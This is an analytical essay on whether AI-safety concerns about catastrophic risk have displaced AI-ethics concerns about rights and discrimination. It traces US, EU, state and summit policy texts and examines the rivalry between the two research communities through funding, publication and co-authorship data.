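An instruction to delete diversity from official guidance scores higher on civil rights than a law that makes employers check their software for bias. The RAISE Act scores almost the same on rights as on safety, although it is about disasters. Scores can also vary for the same law. SB 53, a California safety law, appears twice with safety scores of 55 and 44, perhaps because each entry covers a different part of it.

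Headed sections and binding duties are cruder measures, but they are harder to misread. A heading shows that the drafters treated a subject separately, and the section under it often assigns tasks to named officials. Someone who ignores a binding duty can face consequences.

A law can mention many more risks than it regulates. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) draws on a line-by-line reading of government and company policies, done without language models. It found 23 kinds of risk in the EU's AI Act and data protection law together, but only seven for which the AI Act imposes mandatory requirements. Many of the others appear in recitals, which explain a law's aims but are not binding.

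### What hundreds of documents cover

AGORA, the largest collection of AI policy texts, is run by CSET, a Georgetown think tank launched with money from Open Philanthropy. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 American federal documents from AGORA, dated January 2020 to January 2026. A language model had recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it described detailed measures against them.

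| Risk | Documents that mention it | With detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and security flaws | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 32 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |

Dangerous capabilities come up more often than discrimination, but the counts don't establish which field's central concerns appear in more documents. For AI ethics, between 87 and 171 documents mention discrimination or unequal performance, a range rather than a single total because some documents mention both. For AI safety, between 123 and 161 mention dangerous capabilities or AI pursuing its own goals. The table omits the category for weapons and cyberattacks because the study's appendix swaps its definition with the one for fraud, so the correct count could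 be either 112 or 160.

Hung and colleagues gave every document the same weight, so a narrow bill that never reached a vote counts as much as a major presidential order. The classifications are also uncertain. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the project chose its language model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The researchers' website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, describes a systematic validation study as still under way. The Initiative also warns that the model tends to classify a document as covering a risk when the document only uses governance language.

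The collection probably makes rights look weaker than they are because it generally excludes laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. One such law, the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids employers to reject applicants because they are Black, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. Legislators who write nothing new about discrimination may therefore be relying on existing law. No old law of similar reach covers an AI system that escapes human control.

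Reports by American state AI committees mention rights much more often than catastrophic risk. In *Regulating AI* (2026), Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues read all 18 reports that these committees had published. Eleven mentioned unfair discrimination, two mentioned dangerous capabilities, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, although nearly half of the research literature used for comparison did. All but Vermont's report came out in 2023 or later, so most of these committees were writing during or after the alarm about AI causing human extinction.

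The committees seem to have been more interested in AI's benefits than in either kind of danger, and many of their proposals were vague. The people they consulted may help explain this. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and only three from civic groups. Businesses that want to sell AI to a state may compete more strongly for its attention than AI safety does.

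African governments show a similar pattern. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements made since 2023, along with national AI strategies. Every government presented AI as a route to economic development. The risks they discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Very few discussed more capable future systems or the concentration of power in the companies that build them. Iluobe and Selvan want those dangers to get more attention, so their findings are unlikely to reflect a bias toward rights.

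People in both AI safety and AI ethics can find evidence in these texts that their concerns are neglected. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws and other instruments on how they treated 29 kinds of risk. A risk scored 0 if the text left it out, 1 if the text only mentioned it, and 3 if the text included measures and a way to enforce them. The average score was 0.64.

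None of these studies breaks its results down by year in a way that would show whether one subject replaced the other, so we have to read the most important texts in chronological order.

### Adding catastrophe to rights in Washington

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The examples under the first principle include hospital software that was bad at predicting sepsis, and the principle had little to do with human extinction. The Blueprint had no section on catastrophic risk and was not binding.

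In January 2023 NIST, the federal standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework lists seven qualities of trustworthy AI, including privacy and fairness "with harmful bias managed". It also advises developers to stop work safely if "catastrophic risks are present", so federal guidance had briefly addressed catastrophic risk before the public alarm about AI that spring.

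President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, is a better test of the distraction claim because it came five months after the statement on extinction. One of its longest sections covered safety and security, and others covered workers, equity and civil rights, consumers and patients, and privacy. Even Buolamwini called the order comprehensive.

Biden's executive order created more new duties for companies on safety than on rights. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The order defined the models of concern partly by their potential to help people make weapons or to evade human control. Its section on civil rights mostly directed agencies to write guidance and enforce existing laws. The Labor Department, for example, had to publish guidance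 for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when hiring with AI.

Rights received more protection in the rules for the government's own use of AI. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to test AI that affected people's rights, such as welfare fraud detectors, and to look for discrimination and reduce it. An agency that couldn't meet these and other minimum standards by December generally had to stop using the system. This was probably the strongest federal rule on AI and discrimination so far, and it came from an order that critics might have expected to neglect the subject.

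| Federal text | Place of rights | Place of catastrophic risk | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, 2022 | All five principles | No section | Nobody |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Privacy and fairness among seven qualities | A brief warning | Nobody |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy | Much of the safety section | Agencies and developers of the largest models |
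| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Passages on free speech, workers and deepfakes | Passages on weapons, biosecurity and control of AI | Nobody directly |

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI shows that a government could act on catastrophic risk and rights at once, and its rights sections were large enough to give hundreds of officials work. The administration might still have done more about discrimination if nobody had raised the risk of extinction. Its officials had been working on rights since well before 2023, and some of them spent the summer of that year on biological weapons and reporting thresholds.

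### What outlasted the change of president

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the order's binding catastrophic-risk requirement, that companies report on the largest models, at the same time as its sections on equity and civil rights.

When the budget office replaced its 2024 rules on agencies' use of AI in April 2025, it kept some protections for rights. Agencies still had to test "high-impact" AI, including systems that affect civil rights. They also had to assess its effects and give people a way to appeal. But the office dropped the separate instruction to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

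Catastrophic risk fared better than rights in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for the government to evaluate advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also recommended screening customers who order synthetic DNA and researching how to understand and control AI systems. Its passage on free speech called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

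Work on catastrophic risk had become easier to defend because the administration could treat it as a national security issue. A Republican official who distrusted "AI safety" could still want to know whether a Chinese model helped people write malware. The plan also presented some safety research as a way to keep America competitive, and Carvão and colleagues classify its passage on interpretability as industrial policy.

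Discrimination was harder to present under another name, because a rule against biased hiring software is hard to describe without mentioning race or sex. The administration had made opposition to diversity programmes one of its main causes, and Trump signed the order against "woke AI" on the day the plan was released.

AI safety kept its place in the plan and AI ethics lost its own, but there is little reason to think that the passages on weapons caused the deletions on diversity. The same administration also cancelled research grants on diversity in subjects that had nothing to do with AI.

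### Two sets of duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best evidence that a law can add rules on catastrophic risk without dropping rules on rights, because its drafts date from both before and after the alarm about catastrophic risk from AI. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, concentrated on uses of AI that threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as the ones behind chatbots.

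The final law, adopted in 2024, added a chapter on those models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Its recitals mention weapons, loss of human control and models that copy themselves.

The rules on rights grew too. The European Parliament added a duty for public bodies and some companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. For example, a bank that wants to use software to assess loan applicants has to consider which groups the software might harm. The final law also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The largest fines, up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, are for banned practices such as scoring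 citizens on their social behaviour. Fines for breaking the rules for general-purpose models are at most 3 percent.

Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the Act as focused on present harms rather than speculative future ones. Their description is true of most of the text, but it leaves out the chapter on systemic risk.

Rights lost ground most clearly later, in the code of practice that tells developers how to comply with that chapter. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The final code, published in July 2025, named four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must still consider whether a model creates other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they do not have to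 treat discrimination as one.

Space on a short list of priorities is nearly fixed, so its drafters have to leave things out. They dropped discrimination but kept most of the catastrophic risks. The loss was limited because the Act's rules on hiring, lending and policing still covered discrimination, which may even be why the drafters dropped it.

Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026), twelve hours of talks between the Parliament and member states ended without a deal on 28 April 2026. The proposal didn't postpone the duties for models with systemic risk, which had applied since August 2025.

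Protections for people such as rejected loan applicants could therefore start later than protections against AI-designed viruses. But the bans on the worst abuses of rights had taken effect first, in February 2025. The Commission blamed the delay on unfinished technical standards, and many companies had lobbied for a delay. The high-risk rules affect far more businesses than the rules for the largest models, so they have more opponents.

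### Summits and institutes

A summit can cover less than legislation can, because it lasts two days and its declaration has to suit dozens of governments. The British government gave most of the agenda at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to catastrophic risk. Three of the four discussions about risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered harm to society, including threats to democracy and civil rights.

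The declaration was more balanced. In it, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but also called for work on human rights, fairness, privacy and bias. Britain had said beforehand that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with discrimination, which was a reasonable division of labour provided they did so.

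At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments made "safety, innovation and inclusivity" their shared aims. Sixteen AI companies promised to define the level of risk at which they would refuse to develop or release a model. This voluntary commitment was the most specific to come out of the summits, and it concerned severe risks.

The Paris summit in February 2025 reversed the emphasis. Its declaration called for inclusive, sustainable and ethical AI, and it discussed jobs, energy use and the gap between rich and poor countries. It praised the earlier summits' work on safety but had no comparable warning of catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the text didn't adequately address national security.

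The 2025 Paris declaration could have covered both catastrophic risk and inclusion, so nobody needed to drop one to make room for the other. The French hosts wanted investment and broad participation, and warnings of disaster suited neither aim. Rights outlasted catastrophic risk in Paris, but the reverse happened in Washington the same year, so which subject stays in a policy text seems to depend on who writes it.

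Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute had started in 2023 with plans to study dangerous capabilities, loss of control and effects on society. The government said the renamed institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech.

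This looks more like displacement than anything in Biden's order or the AI Act, because one institute with one staff dropped a subject from AI ethics and kept several from AI safety. But bias had always been a minor part of its work, and the new name also dropped "safety", the word that people worried about extinction had fought to establish. Researchers who study how AI might escape control could stay at the institute if they could explain why it was a security problem.

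The American government made a similar change in June 2025, when its safety institute became CAISI. The new mandate listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as priorities but didn't mention discrimination. The government also asked the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

### Advisers paid by donors

Some critics think rich donors put catastrophic risk into American policy by funding the people who write it. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. One of them was the fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office whom Loi and colleagues mention. Two months later Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank with more than $15 million in recent grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft Biden's order.

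Critics argued that these advisers would steer Congress towards distant dangers and towards rules that suited the leading AI companies. An adviser could do this without pushing for a particular bill, for example by suggesting a witness on biological weapons when a senator asks who knows about AI.

Horizon replied that it was non-partisan and didn't tell its fellows what to recommend. Its defenders added that Congress has very few people who understand AI, so somebody has to supply them. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate, through a scientific association.

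The texts partly support the critics. RAND's reported role could help explain why the strongest new duty on companies in Biden's order concerned safety. But the same order had whole sections on rights, so if the advisers were supposed to displace rights, they did not succeed.

Congress's record fits the critics' argument even less well. Despite the fellows, Congress passed no general law on catastrophic risk. The most notable new federal law on AI harms was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers sexual images published without consent, including images made with AI. This harm is already happening, and its victims are mostly women and girls.

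A published text doesn't show which adviser suggested a sentence or what an adviser persuaded a senator to leave out. A better test would compare offices that hosted a Horizon fellow with similar offices that didn't, counting their bills on catastrophic risk and on rights before and after the fellow arrived. Senators who already worry about catastrophe may be more likely to ask for such a fellow, so a difference between the offices wouldn't prove that the fellow caused it.

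### The state laws of 2025 and 2026

With little binding federal law on AI, states wrote their own. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These risks include models that help with weapons or evade their developers' control. Large developers must publish their plans for managing such risks and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

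New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report a critical incident within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

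These laws restore some of what Trump revoked, and they are harder to undo. The federal reporting duty lasted about fifteen months before Trump ended it with one signature. Opponents of SB 53 would have to persuade California's legislature, Congress or a court to remove it.

All three states also have rules on biased hiring software. New York City began enforcing its audit law in 2023. California's civil rights regulator adopted rules on automated hiring decisions that took effect in October 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that discriminates. These places were already acting on rights when they adopted laws on catastrophic risk, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit on what a government can handle.

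A weaker version of the distraction claim could still be right. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' power to discipline or fire workers based on an algorithm's output. He thought the bill was too broad and pointed to other rules on automated decisions. We don't know whether he would have signed it in a year without a safety bill, but he did sign several other AI bills that autumn, including one on chatbots that talk to children.

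Colorado's experience suggests a different reason why rights laws struggle. In 2024 the state passed the broadest American law against algorithmic discrimination, but legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's.

Colorado's law was written to cover employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and hospitals, as well as the companies that sell them software. SB 53's main duties apply to a handful of AI developers, several of which had already published safety plans. Legislators who vote for SB 53 will hear complaints from a few technology companies, but a vote for a law like Colorado's may bring complaints from every large employer in their districts.

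## Does the rivalry follow standing rather than money?

There is little sign that AI ethics has lost much money, press coverage or legislation to AI safety, yet people in the two fields have publicly attacked each other since at least 2020. Competition for standing could explain this, because a group can lose standing even while it gets more of all three. But people also attack ideas they think are wrong, even when nobody's standing is at stake.

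### Telling the motives apart

Competition for status, competition for money and plain disagreement should each produce hostility at different times and between different people.

| | Status | Money | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility rises when | a group's share of attention falls, even if its level rises | a group loses grants or expects to | one side makes claims that the other thinks are wrong |
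| It is strongest between people who | want the same seats and audiences | apply to the same funders | hold the most opposed views |
| It fades when | the group's standing is secure | the group's funding is secure | someone changes their mind |

Suppose reporters writing about AI's dangers call an ethics researcher ten times one year and a safety researcher twice. The next year they call the ethics researcher twenty times and the safety researcher forty. She gets twice as many calls as before, but she is no longer the main authority. She will resent him more than before if she wants that role, but she should be fairly pleased if she only wants more coverage of biased software.

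Disagreement could also make her angry, because his forty calls may put forty claims in print that she thinks are false. A field that gains attention usually spreads its claims more widely at the same time, so timing alone can't show whether the rivalry comes from status or disagreement, though it is more useful for distinguishing either from money.

### The disputes in order

The best-known description of the hostility came from Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing who had then been working on AI safety at OpenAI for about five months. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he told a student club in Texas that AI ethics and AI alignment, his term for AI safety, were "two communities that despise each other". Häggström (2022) dates the lecture to 14 November, three days after FTX filed for bankruptcy and about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

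Aaronson had planned to enter his ideas in an essay contest run by the FTX Future Fund, which no longer existed. But he attributed the hostility to each side's worries and politics, not to money. He said that people who fear racist software and people who fear extinction might each feel that the others were missing the point, and that the first group was almost entirely on the left, while the second was often centrist or libertarian.

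His remark is one of several public disputes that we can set against what had just happened to money and attention.

| Date | Dispute | Money shortly before | Attention shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2020 | Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a snide remark about AI ethics on Twitter | No known shift | Timnit Gebru's exit from Google had put AI ethics in the news |
| 14 November 2022 | Aaronson describes the hostility | Safety had just lost FTX | The FTX scandal had embarrassed effective altruism |
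| 30 November 2022 | Gebru criticises effective altruism and AI safety in *Wired* | Safety had just lost FTX | The scandal continued, and ChatGPT came out the same day |
| 31 March 2023 | Gebru and three co-authors criticise the pause letter | No known loss to ethics | The letter had drawn heavy coverage |
| May 2023 | Former Google employees criticise Geoffrey Hinton | No known loss to ethics | Hinton's warning was front-page news |
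| June 2023 | *Nature* objects to talk of an AI doomsday | No known loss to ethics | The statement on extinction had just appeared |
| April 2024 | Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres link the pursuit of superhuman AI to eugenics | Ethics had gained renewed grants and a $200 million pledge | Present harms still got more coverage than extinction |

The order of events doesn't fit well with competition for money. We don't know of a funder that had moved money from ethics to safety just before any of these cases. Gebru's *Wired* essay focused the most on money, but it appeared just after safety had lost one of its largest donors. She was also writing about sums that safety had received the year before, so she may not have been reacting to recent events.

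The status explanation can't be tested if attacks on rising and falling rivals both count as support. It could attribute the attacks in the spring of 2023 to a rival's rise, and the essay in November 2022 to a rival's fall, since the FTX scandal had made effective altruism an easier target. The prediction about falling shares is more useful because it could turn out to be false.

The status explanation's prediction fits 2023 fairly well. Häggström describes a surge of complaints after the two open letters of that spring. At the time, AI ethics was probably getting more attention than before, in both news coverage and its leading critics' Twitter followings, but losing share to the warnings about extinction.

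The open letters also contained the claims that the critics thought were wrong. Even if nobody in AI ethics had cared about status, we would expect a surge of criticism in the weeks after thousands of people signed a letter about losing control of civilisation.

### The reply to the pause letter

The critics explained their objections in more detail in the exchange over the pause letter. The letter, dated 22 March 2023, cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper that had led to Gebru's departure from Google. Nine days later, Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply.

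They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed these in 2021, which was a mild claim to credit. But they objected mostly to the letter's account of the danger. They thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good ideas, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames the harms of AI on the people and corporations that deploy it, and calls for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

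The best evidence of rivalry for an audience is a sentence from the reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter, which Axbom (2023) quotes in *I also urge you to read this just-published message*. The four who wrote it were "not surprised" that a longtermist organisation had written such a letter, but they were "dismayed" by the number of computing professionals involved. They had long disagreed with the institute and were upset that members of their own profession had sided with it.

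Another researcher whose work the letter cited complained that other risks don't get the same "Hollywood-level attention", according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. This complaint is about those risks' share of attention, so it would make sense even if they were getting record coverage.

Someone who cared only about preventing harm could have made both complaints, so neither proves a wish for status. But both are about who listens to whom. By contrast, PC Gamer reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, and there is little reason to think AI ethics would otherwise have received that money.

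### Does security end the hostility?

If competition for money caused the hostility, the hostility should have eased once ethics groups had more money. The Ford Foundation increased its yearly support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, in August 2023, and three months later ten foundations made their $200 million pledge. The following April, Gebru and Torres published one of the most hostile papers in the dispute, arguing that the pursuit of superhuman AI grew out of a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics.

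At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said her interest in writing that paper was "primarily" in the eugenics angle. This is evidence of plain disagreement, about history and morals as well as risk. It isn't conclusive, because few people would tell an audience that they had written a paper to protect their standing.

Arvind Narayanan, an established professor with a growing public following, withdrew his own version of the distraction claim. This could be a case of hostility fading once someone's position is secure, but he may simply have changed his mind about the facts.

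A list of famous quarrels is also a biased sample, because it leaves out the months when one field gained a lot of money or attention and nobody complained. A fairer test would take every large shift in grants or coverage and count the hostile articles that followed each one.

### Separate circles of researchers

Roytburg and Miller give the most detailed picture of how far apart the two fields are. They began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language technology, ethics and security. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, checked the results with a language model, and were left with 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The two fields were almost equal in size, and both grew over the period.

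They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. Their main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations took place within one group. This division seems odd, given that they also classed 51 percent of these authors as "mixed" because their papers contained vocabulary from both fields.

The two figures fit together because they appear to describe different people. Among safety researchers' collaborations, 73.5 percent were with other safety researchers, and the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 percent. The overall figure is higher than both, which looks like a mistake but need not be. Suppose 100 collaborations cross the divide. The two percentages then imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics. Each crossing counts against both fields' own figures but only once in the total, so the share within one group is

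*(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%*

This matches the published figure exactly, and the arithmetic works only if everyone counted is on one side or the other. The calculation therefore probably left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If it left them out, the 83.1 percent describes only the specialists, and the 51 percent weren't counted. The division among specialists is real, since about half their collaborations would have stayed within one group if they had chosen partners without regard to field.

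The 51 percent figure probably overstates how many researchers work in both fields. A single term from the other field's list was enough to classify an author as mixed, and the lists include very common words, such as "testing" and "validation" for safety and "transparency" for ethics. A researcher who had written five papers on biased lending would be classified as mixed if one abstract mentioned validation.

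Authors with more papers have more chances to use such a word. Only about 9 percent of authors with a single paper were mixed, close to the 9.5 percent of papers that were mixed, so much of the jump to 51 percent may come from counting more papers per person.

Other results also suggest a milder division than the "schism" Roytburg and Miller describe. They counted the pairs of researchers connected by a chain of at most five collaborations.

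| Pair of researchers | Linked within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two in safety | 23.6% |
| One in each field | 16.9% |
| Two in ethics | 15.0% |

If the labels had been assigned at random, 21.5 percent of cross-field pairs would have been linked, so the gap between the fields is real. But an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be linked to someone in safety than to someone else in ethics. AI ethics seems to be a loose collection of small groups as well as separate from safety.

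Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains between the two sides. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 53 percent. So a few prolific authors connect most of this network, however we divide it.

### Why separation isn't rivalry

A map of collaborations can't show whether AI safety and AI ethics are rivals. Heart surgeons and dermatologists rarely write papers together because they have different training, methods and patients, not because they resent each other. Two chemists in the same laboratory may publish together for years while competing bitterly for credit.

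Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never refer to the other field. Only 32 of the roughly 3,500 papers were openly confrontational, fewer than the 59 that seriously tried to connect the two fields. Another 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side without working through their differences.

Only 5.5 percent of the ethics papers that mentioned safety were confrontational, and only 0.9 percent of the safety papers that mentioned ethics were. If the two groups mainly wanted the respect of other researchers, we would expect more attacks in the conferences and journals that confer it. Most of the disputes in the dated list took place in magazines, open letters and social media posts, which reach a wider public. This supports the prediction that hostility is strongest where the two groups want the same audience. Peer review may also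 remove hostile remarks that a magazine editor would welcome.

The confrontational papers also concentrated on particular subjects. More than a third dealt with how AI systems learn what people want, compared with a tenth of the papers that didn't engage with the other field. None dealt with making systems robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the unengaged papers. A minister might well ask a researcher which people's values AI should follow, but is much less likely to ask about a method for resisting corrupted inputs. So confrontation occurs on subjects where researchers can win public authority. But people also disagree most about values, so the pattern is just as consistent with disagreement.

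### What researchers say about their motives

The direct evidence on motives is thin. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that existing studies of the AI safety community are partial and that equivalent work on AI ethics is "largely lacking". They leave open how far the source of funding makes researchers more confrontational.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from 17 interviews that Bo and colleagues conducted after their survey. They were studying why the two fields do so little research with human participants, not rivalry. They recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the fields together, so people who despise the other side were probably less likely to attend.

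One interviewee, a governance researcher, came close to describing rivalry. Participants felt that the conference still reflected AI safety more than AI ethics, and the researcher explained this by saying that "the safety groups have money and presence". That explanation combines the two things we are trying to separate. Money can pay for presence by covering travel and staff, so someone who feels outnumbered may have no reason to distinguish between them.

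Another interviewee thought the two communities had the same goals but different methods. The survey partly supports this. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers largely agreed on how serious four dangers were, including biased decisions and human extinction, although governance researchers expected them sooner. Disagreement about risks therefore doesn't explain much of the division between these researchers. It could still explain the public quarrels, whose participants hold much stronger views.

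Interviewees who spoke about prestige mostly meant the prestige of research methods. One technical researcher avoided studies with human participants because she wanted to be "accepted as a theoretical researcher" and feared that colleagues would think she was there only because she was a woman. A doctoral student disguised an interest in AI's social effects so that a supervisor would still see the work as ordinary AI research. Both worried about their standing with other computer scientists rather than with a rival camp. A third interviewee suspected that people in AI safety are prejudiced against traditional universities, which is closer to a dispute between communities over whose research counts.

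The survey also asked what had kept people from doing research with human participants, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4.

| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

Money mattered much more than reputation in this survey, and the different kinds of researcher didn't differ significantly in how much lack of funding affected them. But the question was about the cost of a kind of research, not about feelings towards another field. It is also easier to say in a survey that you lack money than that you worry about what colleagues think.

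Two accounts by people who know the fields well give more weight to recognition than to money. Campos and Schiff attribute the resentment to competition for both attention and funding, but their two examples, the complaints about Hinton and the criticism of the pause letter, concern support and recognition rather than a lost grant.

Häggström reports that the AI safety people he talks to almost never express annoyance at the work of AI ethicists. They are frustrated by the insistence that talk of AI safety is harmful and should stop. On this account, they resent a challenge to their right to speak rather than a loss of funds. But these are one man's conversations with people on his own side, and he is angry himself, calling the way Gebru and Torres shortened Hinton's remark about bias "malicious".

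Researchers could get better evidence without asking people directly about envy. They could ask people in AI ethics about a year when their grants grew but reporters and officials consulted someone else, and people in AI safety about a year when the reverse happened. They could also add each paper's date and its authors' funders to the sorted collection that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published, then check whether confrontation rose as AI ethics lost share, and whether it was more common among researchers who depend on the same donors as the field they criticise.
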